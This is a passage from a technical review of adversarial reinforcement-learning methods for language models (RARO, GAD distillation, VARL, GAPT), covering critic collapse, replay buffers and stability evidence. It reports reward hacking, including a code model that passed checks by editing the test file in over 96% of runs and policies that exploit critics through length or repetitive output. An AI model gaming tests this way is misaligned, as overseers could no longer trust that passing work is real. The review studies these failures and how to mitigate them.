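| Separate models for generator and critic | 39.4% | 1.9 |
| No tie option | 38.6% | 2.7 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | 4.4 |
| Critic gives its verdict without written reasoning | 35.9% | 5.4 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers | 35.7% | 5.6 |

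The run without the buffer did worst. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely. The critic then defaulted to "tie", and the policy stopped improving. The final model performed about as well as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no critic and takes far less compute.

The damage may be even worse than the table shows. Cai and Provilkov evaluate the checkpoint with the best validation score, so the 35.4% probably comes from before the critic failed or soon after. The last checkpoint could have been worse.

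They attribute the oscillation to the critic's forgetting. In their account, the policy cycles through a fixed set of strategies that raise its reward without improving its answers, much as a GAN's generator moves among kinds of image that the discriminator no longer checks for. To prevent this, they use the buffer to keep old strategies among the critic's training examples for the whole run.

RARO's buffer holds older samples than the ones in the reward-model experiments, but an old exploit's share of it shrinks as training continues. If training samples evenly from the buffer, an exploit that the policy used for 30 of the first 300 steps supplies 5% of the critic's pairs at step 300 and 1% at step 1,500. It is unclear whether 1% is enough to maintain a defence against the exploit, and this probably depends on how similar the exploit is to newer ones.

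### Why a losing critic turns to ties

Cai and Provilkov report the collapse but do not derive it. The reward formulas suggest an explanation, but Cai and Provilkov did not test it.

Suppose that on some kind of pair the critic picks the expert answer with probability e, picks the generated answer with probability g, and declares a tie with probability t. Its mean reward is e + 0.55t. GRPO reinforces a verdict in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the mean, and for a tie that difference is

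0.55 − (e + 0.55t) = (1 − t)(0.55 − a), where a = e/(e + g).

Here a is the critic's accuracy when it does choose. So training makes ties more likely exactly when a is below 55%, regardless of how common ties already are.

The critic gets an even higher reward, 1, for picking the expert answer, but to learn this it has to be able to tell which answer is the expert's. The expert answer is answer 1 in some pairs and answer 2 in others, so training pushes a critic that can't tell them apart toward both verdicts.

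If a critic is guessing and its 16 verdicts on a pair are 4 ties, 6 for the expert answer and 6 for the generated one, the mean reward is 0.5125 and a tie has an advantage of +0.0375. When the expert answer comes first as often as second, the verdicts "answer 1" and "answer 2" each have an average reward of 0.5, an advantage of −0.0125, so the only consistent push is towards the tie.

A critic that the policy has just learned to fool gains more from declaring ties than one that guesses. If it picks the expert answer in only 30% of its choices, switching to ties raises its average reward by 0.25 (0.55 − 0.30), five times the gain of 0.05 (0.55 − 0.50) at 50%. It could instead learn to recognise the new exploit, which would give a reward of up to 1, but that takes time and helps only until the policy changes to another exploit. Declaring a tie gives 0.55 immediately, whichever exploit the policy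 uses. Repeated swings in the contest could therefore drive the critic to declare ties every time.

When every verdict is a tie, every generated answer earns 0.6, so the policy receives no reward signal. The critic also stops learning, because every tie earns it 0.55 and nothing in its reward encourages it to start choosing between answers again, even if it could now choose correctly. At a tie rate of 99.9%, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 verdicts would contain any verdict other than a tie. The KL penalty still applies, but it is weak because its coefficient is 0.001.

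The run in which the critic gave verdicts without written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. In that run, the critic declared a tie every time, regardless of the answers' quality, and learning stalled. A small model that has to judge a calculus answer without first working through the problem is probably close to guessing, which by the formula is enough to cause ties. If so, the critic can collapse without a cycle, just because the policy's answers are too hard for it to judge.

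The explanation also leads to a prediction that would be easy to check. With τ_crit at 0.45 instead of 0.55, declaring a tie earns less reward on average than guessing, so a critic that merely cannot tell the answers apart should guess at random instead of declaring ties. A critic that the policy is fooling, with an accuracy below 45%, should still declare ties. Rerunning the two failed variants at that setting would show whether they failed for different reasons.

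### Seventy per cent ties without collapse

Training can succeed even when the critic often declares a tie. In the full method, the critic's share of ties rose to about 70% within the first 150 steps and stayed there while the policy kept improving. A perfect run would end at 100%, because a policy as good as the experts deserves a tie every time. A total collapse would produce the same verdicts, so you would need an outside measure of accuracy to tell them apart.

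A group provides a learning signal only if its verdicts differ. If each verdict were independent and had a 70% chance of being a tie, only 0.3% of groups of 16 would be all ties. At 99%, the share would be 85%. Real verdicts are not independent, since an easy question tends to produce ties for the whole group, so the actual share of groups with no signal will have been higher. Still, the signal disappears only when the tie rate is near the very top of the range.

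Cai and Provilkov also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes how RARO treats a nearly unanimous group. If the critic declares 15 ties and rejects one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −0.56 and the others get +0.04. With the division, the figures would be −3.87 and +0.26. Leaving it out means that one stray verdict from an uncertain critic does much less harm, and that the training signal fades as ties become more common instead of amplifying noise.

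Many of the ties must have gone to wrong answers. The policy finished at 41.3% accuracy on the test problems. If its accuracy in training was similar, even a critic that declared a tie for every correct answer would have had to declare one for about half of the wrong answers to reach 70%. On DeepMath, checking an answer often means solving the problem again, so it's not surprising that a model with 1.5 billion parameters so often found no reason to prefer either answer.

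A separate test shows that the trained critic could still tell better answers from worse ones. Cai and Provilkov had the trained policy write 16 answers to each problem and ran a knockout tournament with the critic as judge, taking four votes per match. Accuracy rose from 41.6% for a single answer to 53.6% for the tournament's winner. The second answer in each match advanced unless the first got a majority, so a critic that always declared ties would have picked winners by position alone and would not have raised accuracy. The same test on the critic from the run without a buffer would have measured how much of its ability to judge answers it had lost.

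### How far the evidence reaches

The error margins on the ablations are about ±1.9 points, calculated by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test problems and recalculating the score. With 635 problems and an accuracy of around 40%, this is almost exactly one standard error. It covers variation from the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, which can be large when two learning systems react to each other. A second run with a different random seed might oscillate earlier, later or not at all.

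Even if we accept the bootstrap's error estimates, Cai and Provilkov claim too much when they call every component essential. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Removing the buffer or the critic's reasoning lowered the score by about twice that. Removing the tie option lowered it by one standard error and splitting the model in two lowered it by less, so either result could be chance. Testing all the variants on the same problems may make the comparison more precise, but we can't work out by how much from the published figures. The change in the training curves is stronger evidence for the buffer than the 5.9-point drop.

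The evidence for cycling is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. Cai and Provilkov state that the policy cycles through a fixed set of strategies, but they do not name or show any strategy that came back. They observed the critic reward going up and down, and interpreted this as the return of old exploits.

This would be easy to check on DeepMath, because the critic sees the final answers and not the policy's reasoning, and a final answer is often a single expression such as "y = x". Listing the wrong answers that the critic preferred at each peak of the policy's reward would show whether the same kinds recur. One could also save the policy's answers from step 100 without training on them, and measure the critic's accuracy on them every 50 steps. If the critic were forgetting, its accuracy would fall on that fixed set while rising on current answers.

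RARO's design rules out one of the two general causes of cycling, a loop in the preferences. During training, RARO compares each generated answer only with the one expert answer to the question, never with other generated answers. A fixed critic would therefore give each generated answer a single expected reward, and ranking answers by that reward can't produce a loop. If strategies did return, it was because the critic changed.

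The critic may have changed because it forgot what it had learned, or because it overcorrected after each move by the policy, as the critic in the xy game does. The policy's own optimiser can also produce oscillations, as in the runs that Li and colleagues studied, but that is less likely here because keeping old answers in the critic's data was enough to prevent the problem. A decline in performance is even weaker evidence. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle like Game24, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with RARO rose and then fell during training, and so did that of the same model trained with an automatic checker and no critic.

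The buffer's success doesn't prove that it worked by preventing forgetting, because it also gives the critic easier pairs. Early answers are worse than current ones, so the critic should find it easier to pick the expert's answer against them. If it is right on 75% of the old pairs, its overall accuracy stays above the 55% threshold as long as it is right on 35% of the new ones. The buffer could then hold off the collapse into ties by making it worthwhile for the critic to choose, even if no old exploit ever came back. A run that replaced the stored answers with deliberately weak new ones would separate the two effects. Old answers have also steadied the critic in a different setting, where *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that discriminator accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

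### Poetry, where the buffer was not enough

For a task with no correct answers, Cai and Provilkov used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection as expert answers, and GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO's poems beat the human ones in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, while poems from supervised fine-tuning did so in 5.9%.

The policy's and the critic's rewards oscillated during that run, even with the buffer in place. This alone is weak evidence about the quality of the poems. Whenever the critic chooses, one side gets 1 and the other 0, and a tie gives them 1.1 in total on this task, so on the same pairs one reward has to fall when the other rises. The reward on validation prompts is more informative, and it also oscillated, around a rising trend. The policy improved over the run as a whole, but a later checkpoint was not reliably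 better than an earlier one, and choosing the checkpoint with the best validation reward means choosing a high point of the oscillation.

Cai and Provilkov compare the oscillation to that of GANs, in which a strong discriminator can rely on passing quirks of the generator's output. They leave open whether some of it reflects real ambiguity in the task, since several poems in different styles may answer a prompt equally well, or is instability that would make the model worse to use. Elsewhere they remark that the critic may prefer vastly different answers at different points in training, which is compatible with both explanations.

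Ambiguity could keep the policy and the critic cycling even with no exploit and no forgetting. Suppose, for example, that half the human poems end on an image and half on a plain statement, and that neither ending is better. If the policy ends every poem on a statement, the critic can pick whichever poem ends on an image. It will be right 75% of the time, because it is always right when the endings differ and right half the time when they match. The policy then switches to images. The critic's rule is now right only 25% of the time, so the critic reverses it, and the policy switches back. The cycling would stop only if the policy used the two endings equally often, as the human poets do.

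A replay buffer weakens this cycle but doesn't stop it. Once the policy has used both endings equally often, the critic's rule is right on 50% of the stored pairs and 75% of the current ones, or 62.5% overall. That is still better than guessing, so the critic keeps learning the rule and the policy keeps evading it. This happens without any forgetting, so a longer memory would not fully prevent it.

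The critic's reward for declaring a tie, τ_crit, may have added to the oscillation. On poetry, Cai and Provilkov set it to 0.5, which is what a guess earns on average. A critic with even a slight reason to prefer one poem therefore does better to choose than to declare a tie, whereas on DeepMath, where τ_crit was 0.55, it needs to be at least 55% sure. Weak preferences about style would then become verdicts worth 1 or 0 to the policy. This may have kept the poetry run from collapsing into ties and made it swing more. But DeepMath also differs from poetry in subject, and its 1.5-billion-parameter runs used different loss weights, so a poetry run at 0.55 would be needed to show how much of the oscillation the tie reward explains.

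## Adversarial distillation and training the discriminator on past answers

RARO's rewards began to oscillate when its critic was no longer trained on the policy's old answers. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) never trains its critic on old answers, but *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GAD trains stably. Other groups have since run GAD, and one added a store of old answers.

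### Imitating a teacher through its text

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. When the teacher is a commercial model, developers see its answers but not the probabilities behind them. They can fine-tune the student on those answers, but then the student gets no feedback on the answers it writes itself.

GAD supplies that feedback with a discriminator, which is the critic here, while the student is the generator. For a teacher answer y_T and a student answer y_S to the same prompt, the discriminator D gives each a score, and the two sides play

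max over the student, min over D, of E[−log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the teacher's answer always the winner. The student trains with GRPO on eight answers per prompt, and its reward is D(y_S). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that produces the score.

Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one warm-up epoch, while training the discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. They then ran two epochs of adversarial training. GPT-4o rated the student's answers against its own reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 before distillation,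 49.2 after fine-tuning alone and 50.8 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7.

The student and the discriminator have to be well matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the same student scored 49.0, slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### Freezing GAD's discriminator

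To test whether the discriminator needs to keep learning, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one epoch and trained a discriminator on its answers for two. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329. They didn't see this growth when they trained the two jointly, and they describe GAD as stable over thousands of steps.

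The frozen run failed in the same way as the length-seeking generator in Wiliński and colleagues' experiments. The evidence for stability is weaker. The adversarial phase lasts only about 1,600 of the roughly 2,400 steps in the three epochs, and the comparison tracks only answer length. For the main results, Chi and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those of acceptable length, which would hide any later drift.

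Joint training limited the length exploit but didn't remove it. Even the chosen checkpoints had become wordier. The 3-billion-parameter student averaged 339 tokens on the LMSYS test prompts before distillation and 438 after GAD, a third more than its teacher averaged.

### The reward that a perfect discriminator would give

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, by researchers at Meta AI and the University of Missouri, derives a formula for GAD's ideal reward on one prompt with a finite number of possible answers. The teacher writes answer i with probability τᵢ, and each student answer in the discriminator's training data (a "negative") is answer i with probability qᵢ.

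Now look only at the training pairs made up of answers i and j. The teacher wrote i, and the student j, with probability τᵢqⱼ. The reverse has probability τⱼqᵢ. The discriminator's loss is lowest when its predicted probability that the teacher wrote i matches the true share:

σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = τᵢqⱼ / (τᵢqⱼ + τⱼqᵢ).

Solving for the difference in scores gives rᵢ − rⱼ = log(τᵢ/qᵢ) − log(τⱼ/qⱼ), and this holds for every pair if

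r(y) = log(τ(y)/q(y)) + c.

The constant c is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

In GAD the negatives come from the current student, so q is the student's own distribution π. If an update doubles the probability of an answer, that answer's ideal reward falls by log 2, or about 0.69, apart from the shared constant, even though the answer is no worse than before. The discriminator's target therefore changes after every student update.

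A changing reward doesn't have to cause cycling. With log(τ/π) as the reward, a plain policy-gradient step also reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher. If the student took small steps and the discriminator always kept up, the student would move steadily towards the teacher. In practice, the discriminator lags behind and learns from small samples, and the student may take large steps.

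The paper illustrates the effect of old answers with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and the current student 20%. With fresh negatives only, the ideal reward for A exceeds that for B by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77.

Suppose recent students wrote A half the time, and half of the negatives come from them. The mixture then contains 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to

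log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01.

The discriminator still prefers A but reacts less strongly to the latest student.

Under GRPO, however, this change would have no effect. If two of eight answers are A and six are B, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the gap between their scores is 2.77 or 2.01. According to the paper, old answers alter the student's update only if they change the order or relative spacing of the scores. With exact scores, this requires at least three different answers.

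A second example in the paper has three possible answers: a correct one, a hallucinated one and an unhelpful refusal. The student has just switched from hallucinating to refusing, so newly sampled negatives contain few hallucinations. We can use invented probabilities to see what the formula implies in this case.

| | Correct | Hallucinated | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
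| Current student | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Stored answers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ideal reward, fresh negatives only | 0.98 | 0.00 | −1.79 |
| Ideal reward, half stored negatives | 0.98 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

With fresh negatives, the student's average reward is −0.78. A hallucination earns 0.00, which is above average, so GRPO makes hallucinations more likely and the student drifts back to the habit it had just dropped. When half the negatives are stored past answers, the average is −0.58 and a hallucination earns −1.25, so hallucinations become less likely. The discriminator in this example is perfect, so the relapse isn't caused by forgetting in its weights. With fresh negatives, hallucinations score above average only because the discriminator's training data no longer include them.

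### Old answers as negatives

Image researchers trained discriminators on past outputs much earlier. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes a network that makes synthetic images more realistic and a discriminator that tries to spot the network's output. The discriminator trained on batches in which half the fakes came from a buffer of the network's earlier images, so that it would not forget old artifacts. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) attributes oscillation in GANs to the same forgetting.

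*On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows the effect in a tiny GAN whose generator is a single number that should reach zero. Adding one old fake to the discriminator's data reduced the oscillation to a small fluctuation. The discriminator can learn from one fake which way the generator should move, and adding an old fake from the other side of zero lets it also learn where the generator should stop. According to the paper, storing old fakes is inefficient for complex data because the number of examples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension.

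The Meta and Missouri researchers store a pool of 4,096 comparisons, each with its prompt, teacher answer and student answer. Once the pool has enough entries, half of every discriminator batch of 256 comes from it. The expected total loss is then at least half the loss on old comparisons, so the discriminator can't reach a low loss while failing on them. The old comparisons replace fresh ones, so the discriminator trains on no more comparisons than in ordinary GAD. The student trains only on fresh answers.

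New entries push out the oldest, so the pool covers only the last 16 steps of the 748-step adversarial phase. This is even shorter than the 30-step window of Wiliński and colleagues. RARO's buffer, by contrast, keeps answers from the whole run. The small pool can smooth out quick swings, but it doesn't directly protect against slower cycles.

The 2016 buffer discarded entries at random instead of by age, which keeps a few much older examples without enlarging the buffer. If each step replaced 256 random entries in a 4,096-entry pool, about 5% of the pool would be more than 48 steps old.

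A longer memory also has a drawback, because old answers bias the reward. Suppose the student in the A and B example has reached the teacher's 80% while the pool still holds half A and half B. Both answers should now earn the same reward. But the mixture of negatives contains only 65% A, so the ideal score for A is 0.77 higher than for B, and training pushes the student past the teacher. A 16-step pool soon matches the student's current mix, while a store that keeps everything would take far longer.

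The paper proves that old answers reduce the mean squared error of the reward if they lower its variance by more than the square of the bias they add. The proof assumes that a discriminator trained on fresh answers has no bias of its own. The researchers measured neither the drop in variance nor the added bias in real training, so experiments are needed to show whether old answers help.

### What the pool changed in training

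The researchers trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the 192,014 GPT-5 Chat answers released with GAD. The step counts listed for the Qwen student imply that an epoch covered only about half of these answers. For each student, they ran three pairs of GAD runs, with one run in each pair using the pool and the other not. Both runs in a pair used the same warm-up checkpoint and data order. Three judge models rated the results on four sets of prompts. The table shows averages over the four sets, where 50 again means parity with a reference answer, and the gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

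| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning only | GAD | GAD with pool | Gain from pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 | +2.0 |

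The pool raised the score in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. The judges rated the same answers, so, as the researchers point out, the 24 results aren't independent. The gains are small in absolute terms but large compared with the gains from GAD itself. For the Qwen student, GAD without the pool beat plain fine-tuning by only 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the judge.

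In one run they also measured the discriminator's accuracy, which is how often it scored the teacher's answer above the current student's, before each of the 748 updates. An accuracy below 50% means the discriminator scores the student's answer higher more often than not.

| | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
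| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Checks below 50% | 6 | 1 |

The dips in the GAD run look like brief successes by the student, each followed by a correction. They occur in less than 1% of checks, and neighbouring dips could belong to a single episode. Each discriminator was also trained against its own student, so the smoother curve may come from a student that changed more gradually. With one run per method, chance could explain a difference of five dips.

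To compare the final discriminators from both methods directly, the researchers gave them the same answers, eight for each of 128 prompts, all written by the student after its warm-up. The correlation between the two discriminators' rankings of the answers to each prompt averaged 0.80, so they had learned similar but not identical rewards. Two GAD runs with different random seeds might disagree just as much, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

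The same answers could have been used to test for forgetting, but the paper doesn't report whether the final discriminators still scored the teacher's answers above them, and it doesn't trace any particular exploit over time. It shows that recent answers improve GAD, but not that GAD was cycling through old strategies without them.

### When the student's answers all score alike

GAD's training signal can also weaken without cycling. GRPO learns from differences between the scores of the student's answers to the same prompt, but the discriminator is trained only to score the teacher's answer above them. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

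For a teacher score T and student scores r₁ to r_N, the loss is the average of log(1 + exp(rᵢ − T)). This function curves upwards, so spreading the student scores around the same mean always raises the loss. If T is 2, two student answers that both score 0 give a loss of 0.127, while scores of −1 and 1 give 0.181.

Cui and colleagues note that the teacher's score and the student's average do move in real training, so collapse isn't inevitable. Their result seems to conflict with the log-ratio formula, which gives different student answers different scores, but the formula assumes that the teacher sometimes writes each kind of answer the student writes. Under that assumption, raising the score of a good kind of answer helps the discriminator whenever the teacher writes one. A discriminator that can recognise the teacher by style alone gains little from ranking the student's answers.

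In a GAD run of 1,500 steps with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, about 8.6% of groups had scores whose standard deviation was less than 15% of the overall standard deviation at that step. In such groups, GRPO amplifies the noise in the scores. The share of these groups was nearly the same in the first 500 steps as in the last 500, so the critic isn't gradually collapsing. For a smaller Llama student, sampling twice as many answers per prompt only reduced the share from 8.0% to 6.8%.

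Their correction has two parts. The first adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

0.01 × (1/N) Σⱼ (r₍ⱼ₎ − μ − qⱼ)².

Here r₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest score in the group, μ is the group's mean, and qⱼ is now the matching quantile of a standard normal distribution. For eight answers, the term pulls the scores towards distances of 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 on either side of the mean. The second part standardises the student's rewards within each group, then raises each one's absolute value to the power 1.5, keeping the sign, before GRPO computes the advantages. A standardised reward of 2 becomes 2.83 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.35, so the order stays the same while clear differences grow.

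With both parts in place, the share of groups with little spread fell below 2%, and every remaining one consisted of eight identical answers. Qwen2.5-72B's rating of the student on the LMSYS test prompts rose from 48.4 to 50.2, and the student's answers averaged 328 tokens, almost exactly the teacher's length. Human raters also preferred the new answers. The student improved on tests with no judge model as well. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions, strict accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.0%. On the Math500 problems, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.4% before distillation, 44.0% after GAD and 49.6% with the correction.

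The two parts depend on each other. After one adversarial epoch, the extra loss term alone lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 47.5, and the power step alone raised it only to 48.9. After two epochs, the loss term alone reached 49.6, below the 50.3 for both together. Cui and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five random seeds, but the seeds varied only the judge's sampling on the same answers, so the repeats don't measure how much the result would change between training runs.

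The loss term also targets the same spread on every prompt, even if all eight answers are equally good. The discriminator may then separate them by an irrelevant feature, and the power step would strengthen that preference. The improved test scores suggest that this does less harm on average than the original problem. It could still be a problem for prompts with many equally good answers, such as a request for a poem.

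### How stable GAD is

The later experiments support Chi and colleagues on the failure they tested. Neither the Meta and Missouri researchers nor Cui and colleagues report a GAD run that ended in runaway length or in a discriminator that stopped distinguishing between answers. GAD may avoid RARO's collapse because its discriminator cannot declare a tie. If it gives every answer the same score, its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and it can lower that loss by using any feature that separates the teacher's answers from the student's. GPT-5's answers are also easy to tell from those of a much smaller model, as the mean accuracy of 89% shows.

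GAD's length curve, however, could not have revealed the brief dips in accuracy or the groups with almost equal scores. Longer answers remain a problem as well. Cui and colleagues report that GAD raised the average length of a 1.5-billion-parameter student's answers from 318 tokens to 396, against 329 for the teacher. (For the 3-billion-parameter student they list the same averages as Chi and colleagues, to the decimal, so that figure is probably not a second measurement.)

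Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, go further and say that GAD is severely unstable to train, which they attribute to the general difficulty of balancing the generator and the discriminator. The measured GAD runs look less unstable than that.

Their alternative does not use adversarial training. Before any training, they sample one answer per prompt from the student and pair it with the teacher's. After a short warm-up, the student learns from these fixed pairs by Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues report that this matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set while training ten times faster. Much of GAD's benefit on chat prompts may therefore not require a discriminator that keeps learning.

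GAD does much worse on hard mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters on competition problems, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. GAD raised the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 24.2% to 27.5%. Three methods that used a language model to assess the student's answers during training raised it by 37 to 41 points. GAD's discriminator normally starts as a copy of the student, so it may learn to recognise the teacher's style without being able to check a solution. Training the discriminator on old answers as well would not teach it to check solutions.

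## Outside checks and limits on the critic's updates

Besides training the critic on old answers, developers can limit how fast or how often the critic learns, so that neither model gets far ahead of the other. They can also tie the reward to a check that neither model controls, such as unit tests or an encyclopedia. Several recent methods do both, so it is hard to tell which one produced their results.

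### A discriminator behind a verifier

A program can check whether repaired code passes its tests, but not whether the repair is one a programmer would want. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, found that a model trained only to pass the tests learned to rewrite the code from scratch. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), adds a discriminator that estimates the probability D that an answer came from a set of demonstrations, usually human ones. The reward for an answer y multiplies the two signals:

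R(y) = D(y) if y passes the verifier, and 0 otherwise.

A wrong answer gets no reward, even if it reads like human writing, so the generator's average reward is its pass rate times the average D among its passing answers.

Multiplying the signals also changes how a failed critic affects training. If the discriminator gave every answer 0.5, correct answers would earn 0.5 and wrong ones 0, so GRPO would still train the policy to answer correctly. In RARO, a critic that always declares a tie leaves the policy with no signal. A discriminator that is too strong does more damage. If its score D fell to 0.01 for every generated answer, correct answers would earn 0.01 and wrong ones 0. VARL leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the signal for correctness would be 2% as strong as at D = 0.5.

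On Python bug fixing, VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. On short stories, it raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. The third task, Countdown-Code, is an arithmetic puzzle with a deliberate loophole. The model returns both its solution and the test file, so it can pass by editing the tests. When reinforcement learning rewarded only passing the tests, the model exploited this loophole more than 96% of the time at all three KL penalty strengths Damani and colleagues tried. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

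### Four measures that nobody tested separately

Damani and colleagues train the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, so that the generator never learns from an untrained critic. They include only generated answers that passed the verifier in its training data, because wrong answers earn zero reward whatever score D the discriminator gives them, and a discriminator trained on them could reach high accuracy just by recognising mistakes.

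Half of the generated examples come from a buffer of the newest passing answers. The other half come from a reservoir, an approximately uniform sample of all passing answers since the start of the run. The reservoir should keep the critic from forgetting, as RARO's buffer does. The critic updates only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

Damani and colleagues did not test removing each of these measures individually, so their results can't show which ones matter. The runs were also short. At 128 prompts per step, one pass through the data takes about 117 steps on Countdown-Code, 172 on bug fixing and 195 on stories. RARO's run without a buffer began to oscillate only after about 300 steps, so a VARL run this short might have looked stable even without a buffer.

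The ablations test other parts of the method. Without the verifier's reward, the bug-fixing model kept its edits small but did not become more accurate. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference on bug fixing but a large difference on Countdown-Code. This is because, when the rewards are added, a hack that the discriminator fully recognises still gets 1 + 0 = 1, while an honest attempt that fails gets about 0.5. Multiplying the rewards gives both of them 0 and rewards only honest attempts that succeed.

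The ablation most relevant to cycling changed what the discriminator reads. In the standard story runs, it reads another model's short description of each story's plot, characters and style. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely during training. The two set-ups were otherwise identical, so these swings occurred despite all four measures. Keeping length out of the discriminator's input reduced them, much as removing length from the features fixed the padding in Wiliński and colleagues' experiments. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

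Countdown-Code is a rare case in which researchers used a reliable outside test to track a named exploit through a training run. Hacking rose around step 30, fell back quickly and stayed near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as coming from the model.

It is less obvious why the hacks did not return, because about 10% of the demonstrations contain hacks. Suppose hacks make up 2% of the generator's passing answers. An ideal discriminator that compared only current answers with the demonstrations would give a hack 0.1/(0.1 + 0.02) = 0.83 and an honest solution 0.9/(0.9 + 0.98) = 0.48. Because hacks would score higher, their share should rise back towards 10%. The hacks stored in the reservoir may have prevented this. The accuracy limit could also have prevented it, by freezing the discriminator while it still gave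 hacks a low score. A run without the reservoir and another without the limit would separate the two explanations.

### An accompanist that repeated safe chords

A stricter limit on the critic comes from *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to play chords under a live melody. The model has to choose each chord before it hears the note that the chord will accompany. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for harmony, as scored by other learned models, and it learned to exploit this reward by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any tune. The harmony scores were high, but the accompaniment barely varied, which made it dull for the musician playing the melody. A KL penalty was not enough to prevent this.

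GAPT adds a discriminator trained to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in a dataset of songs. The policy receives −log(1 − D) in addition to the harmony reward, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the chords came from the dataset. The discriminator isn't given the melody, so it can penalise monotony but not chords that don't fit the melody, which the harmony reward penalises instead.

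For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updates once for every five policy updates. After that, it updates only when the policy's adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 0.63, so the discriminator learns only when it classifies the model's chords as real more often than not. Against a perfect policy, an ideal discriminator would output D = 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69, so it would not update. VARL's limit is much looser, since it lets the discriminator keep learning until its accuracy reaches 80%.

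This schedule should make the reward rise and fall repeatedly, even in a healthy run. The policy's reward can climb while the discriminator is frozen, and once it passes the threshold, the discriminator updates and pushes it down again.

Wu and colleagues report that, in simulation, reinforcement learning without a discriminator produced good harmony but little variety, while supervised training produced varied output with poor harmony. GAPT kept the harmony high and brought variety close to the level of the dataset. In a blind test, 12 expert musicians played with the systems, and GAPT scored significantly higher on adaptation speed and the musicians' sense of control (p < 0.05).

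These comparisons are with systems that have no discriminator, so they support adding one but not this particular schedule. They also don't show whether repeated chords returned at some point during training. This could happen because the harmony reward always favours repeated chords, while the discriminator trains only on the policy's current output. If the discriminator stopped penalising them after they disappeared from that output, the harmony reward would push the policy back towards them.

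### Three critic updates for every policy update

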